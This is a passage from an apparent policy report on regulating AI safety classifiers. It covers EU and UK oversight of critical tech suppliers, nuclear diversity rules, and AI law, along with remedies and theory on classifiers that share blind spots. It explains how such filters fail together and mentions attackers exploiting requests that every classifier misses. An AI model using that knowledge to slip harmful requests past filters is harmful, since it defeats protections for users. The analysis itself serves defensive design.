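ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the supervisors looked for these dependencies using registers in which financial firms must list their technology contracts. In November 2025, the supervisors designated 19 suppliers as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. An overseer can inspect these suppliers, demand information and make recommendations. A supplier can reject a recommendation if it explains why, but national authorities can then require the banks to act. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control EU regulators would have over American cloud companies.

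No company that mainly develops AI models is on the list. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference on December 2, 2026, indicated that such developers were likely to qualify in future, but gave no timetable. AI companies have expressed interest in joining the list, and DORA lets a supplier apply for designation.

A hosted safety classifier used by a bank would presumably count as a technology service under DORA. The strictest contract terms would apply only if the classifier supported a critical or important function, and a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours probably isn't one. DORA also warns against treating its oversight system as a model for other areas, so extending it to classifiers in schools or pharmacies would need a new law.

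The first year of data doesn't show whether DORA has made finance safer, because there is no earlier year to compare it with. Financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per firm, according to ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026). About a third affected more than one country, though the direct effect on customers was generally limited. According to CNMV's *Report on major ICT-related incidents in the EU financial sector 2025* (2026), a summary by Spain's securities regulator, almost a third of the incidents involved outside companies, and reporting practices still differ between countries.

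### The British version

The United Kingdom also supervises shared suppliers. The Treasury designates "critical third parties", and the Bank of England and two other regulators oversee them. The rules took effect in January 2025 but bind a company only after it is designated, as Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* explains. The Treasury designated the first four, the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, on July 13, 2026.

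Designated companies must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Tech Monitor. Regulators can also write and enforce rules specifically for them, according to the government's press release, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Banks remain responsible for the risks of their suppliers.

In November the Treasury designated five more companies, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, as critical third parties (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). It expects the total to stay small. One of the five, the payments company Form3, already runs its service on several clouds at once, so a supplier can diversify without a rule requiring it.

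Oversight also costs money. The EU charges the designated suppliers for it, and British regulators are consulting until January 19, 2027 on how to recover their costs (Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026)).

The British designation system is too new to judge. Google's London data centre lost power in October 2026, three months after Google Cloud was designated, but this shows only that designation doesn't prevent every outage.

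### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear regulators require variety, but only for particular safety functions. In February 1983, two circuit breakers at the Salem plant in New Jersey should have opened to shut down a reactor automatically, but both failed, and operators shut it down by hand. The breakers were the same type and the same part stuck in each, so the second gave no protection against that fault.

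The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a rule the next year for reactors that fail to shut down when they should. Pressurised-water reactors, the type at Salem, must have separate equipment that starts the emergency water supply and stops the turbine. This equipment must differ in design from the normal shutdown system all the way from the sensors' output to the final device. The two systems can share sensors, so the rule would not have prevented a fault like the one in London, where two controllers relied on the same misleading readings.

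The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on computer systems distinguishes variety in design, equipment, function, people, signals and software, and doesn't treat a second brand as sufficient. In 1993 the Commission told designers of digital systems to look for software faults that could disable a safety function everywhere at once, and to provide a different means of performing any function at risk. Since 2023 it has let plants use risk assessments to justify other solutions.

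The nuclear rules suggest limiting a diversity requirement to the gravest harms. A company whose model could help someone make a nerve agent might need a second check that works differently from its main classifier, while a joke-writing app would not. However, failures to shut down are so rare that the operating record offers little proof that the nuclear rules prevented accidents.

### What AI law requires

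No major AI law or standard in force in December 2026 appears to require a deployer to use more than one safety classifier. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest. Under it, developers "may" make high-risk AI systems robust through technical redundancy, including backup plans. A second classifier is therefore optional, and a copy of the first could count as redundancy. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them.

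The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models lists filtering inputs and outputs among possible safety measures, but doesn't specify how many filters to use. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, but doesn't require them to vary their classifiers.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a voluntary framework that recommends contingency plans for failures of high-risk AI systems from outside suppliers. In a 2024 supplement on generative AI, the institute warns that widely used models can become single points of failure. A company that follows this advice might arrange a backup.

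None of these rules forbids using more than one classifier, though privacy law can discourage it. Under the EU's data protection law, a deployer that sends users' messages to a second vendor generally needs a second data-processing contract. Adding a vendor also means one more company could leak the messages.

### Remedies that don't require a second vendor

Several faults have cheaper remedies than a second classifier. A vendor could announce each retraining in advance and keep the old version available for, say, 90 days. The deployer could then score the same sample of requests with both versions and adjust its threshold before switching. Keeping an old version ("pinning") also preserves its flaws, so vendors would need an exception for urgent repairs. Releasing updates in stages, a practice CrowdStrike adopted after its 2024 crash, limits how many deployers receive a plainly broken update.

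Vendors and deployers could also report incidents to a regulator, as financial firms do under DORA. A useful report would include how long the classifier was down, whether requests went through unfiltered, and which other services failed at the same time. Published accounts of large outages exaggerate how often a backup fails along with the main classifier. Researchers could estimate that rate better if the reports also covered small outages.

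A deployer could leave a vendor more easily if it wrote down what it allows, with labelled examples, in a form that doesn't depend on one vendor's categories. It could then use the examples to set a new classifier's threshold. DORA's overseers already check whether critical suppliers let customers move their data and applications. Preparing the policy and examples takes staff time, but a deployer that never switches vendors can still use the examples to test each update to its current classifier.

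Joint error tests would fill the largest gap in the evidence. A tester would run many vendors' classifiers on the same harmful requests and publish how often each pair missed the same ones, along with each vendor's false positive rate. Ten vendors make 45 pairs, but the tester would have to run each classifier only once per request. Running all ten on 3,800 requests would cost less than $8 at 20 cents per thousand classifications. Paying three people $2 each to label every request would cost $22,800, which is a small amount for an industry to share. The tester should keep the requests secret and replace them regularly, so that vendors can't train on them and attackers can't copy the ones that every classifier missed.

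An appeal is the most direct remedy for people whom a shared classifier wrongly blocks. If 1% of the 9,990 wrongly blocked users appealed each day and a reviewer spent three minutes on each case, the reviews would take about five hours a day. Some people with harmful requests would appeal too, and reviewers would sometimes believe them. A pharmacy could start with appeals about medicines, where a wrong refusal can hurt someone. Appeals would not help users who needed an answer immediately or didn't know that a filter had blocked them.

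### Can developers train classifiers to err differently?

In principle, developers can train accurate classifiers that make different mistakes, even from one dataset. Cohen and colleagues studied two ways to do this in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, a November 2026 paper on classifiers that all fail the same person. Their results are mathematical, and they ran no experiments.

The simpler method is to divide the data in half and train one classifier on each half. Each classifier learns from fewer examples, so it may be less accurate alone, but a chance gap in one half might not appear in the other. Under the paper's assumptions, two such classifiers can have a lower guaranteed maximum rate of joint failure than one classifier trained on all the data and used twice.

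One assumption is that a perfect rule exists among those the classifier could learn. Safety data rarely meet this assumption, because people disagree about what is harmful. Without it, the rate at which two classifiers trained on separate halves of the data are both wrong can lie anywhere between the square of their average error rate and the average itself. If each is wrong 10% of the time, both could be wrong together 1% to 10% of the time.

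The other method uses "replicable" training, in which classifiers trained with the same random settings nearly always give the same verdict on a request, even if the developer collects a fresh dataset for each one. This means that most remaining errors come from the random settings, so a developer can get different errors by retraining with new settings.

Let q be the chance that one classifier gets a particular request wrong, and s the chance that its verdict changes with a fresh dataset. If q is below one half, the chance that k retrained classifiers all get the request wrong is at most

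(2q + √s)ᵏ.

This bound holds for at least a share 1 − √s of the datasets that the developer might have collected. If q is 5% and s is 1%, that share is 90%, and the bound is 4% for two classifiers and 0.03% for five. The guarantee for two is weak, since two fully independent classifiers would both be wrong only 0.25% of the time. Replicable training also needs far more data. Cohen and colleagues conclude that dividing the data is more practical unless the developer wants an enormous number of classifiers.

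Neither method can make up for information missing from the data, such as examples of a rare dialect. Cohen and colleagues warn that running several models gives "false security" on such cases unless independent data support them.

A shared base model can also undo much of the benefit of a second classifier. Suppose that half of the available base models lead to classifiers that miss a certain request 1% of the time, and the other half to classifiers that miss it 19% of the time, for an average of 10%. Two classifiers built on separately chosen base models would both miss the request 1% of the time, compared with 1.8% if they shared a base model but were otherwise independent. Most vendors of guard models start from somebody else's base model, so dividing their own training data would not remove this source of shared errors.

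The theory also weakens the case for judging diversity by the number of vendors. One vendor could sell two classifiers trained on separate data and different base models, and their errors might overlap less than those of classifiers from two vendors that used the same public datasets. Both classifiers would still be exposed to the same vendor outages. To assess shared blind spots, a regulator should therefore ask what data and base models the classifiers use and how often they fail on the same inputs in tests. Information about which companies supply and host them is useful for assessing outage risk.

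### Matching the rule to the fault

| Fault | Rule that fits | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Blind spot in one classifier | A second classifier with a tested minimum of independence, for the gravest harms only | Requests that are hard for both |
| Blind spot that most vendors share | Published joint error tests, and a check that works differently, such as human review | Attacks that the tests don't include |
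| Over-blocking by a shared classifier | Appeals, and tests that count false positives | People who don't know a filter blocked them |
| Outage | A tested backup on a different host | Faults that stop both |
| Bad update | Staged release, with checks on known harmful requests | Faults that appear only in rare conditions |
| Silent retraining | Advance notice and pinned versions | Old flaws in the pinned version |
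| Withdrawal of a classifier | A minimum notice period and a portable policy | Research that depends on the old scores |
| One vendor's failure reaching many deployers | A register of dependencies, and oversight of the largest vendors | Private copies of downloaded weights |
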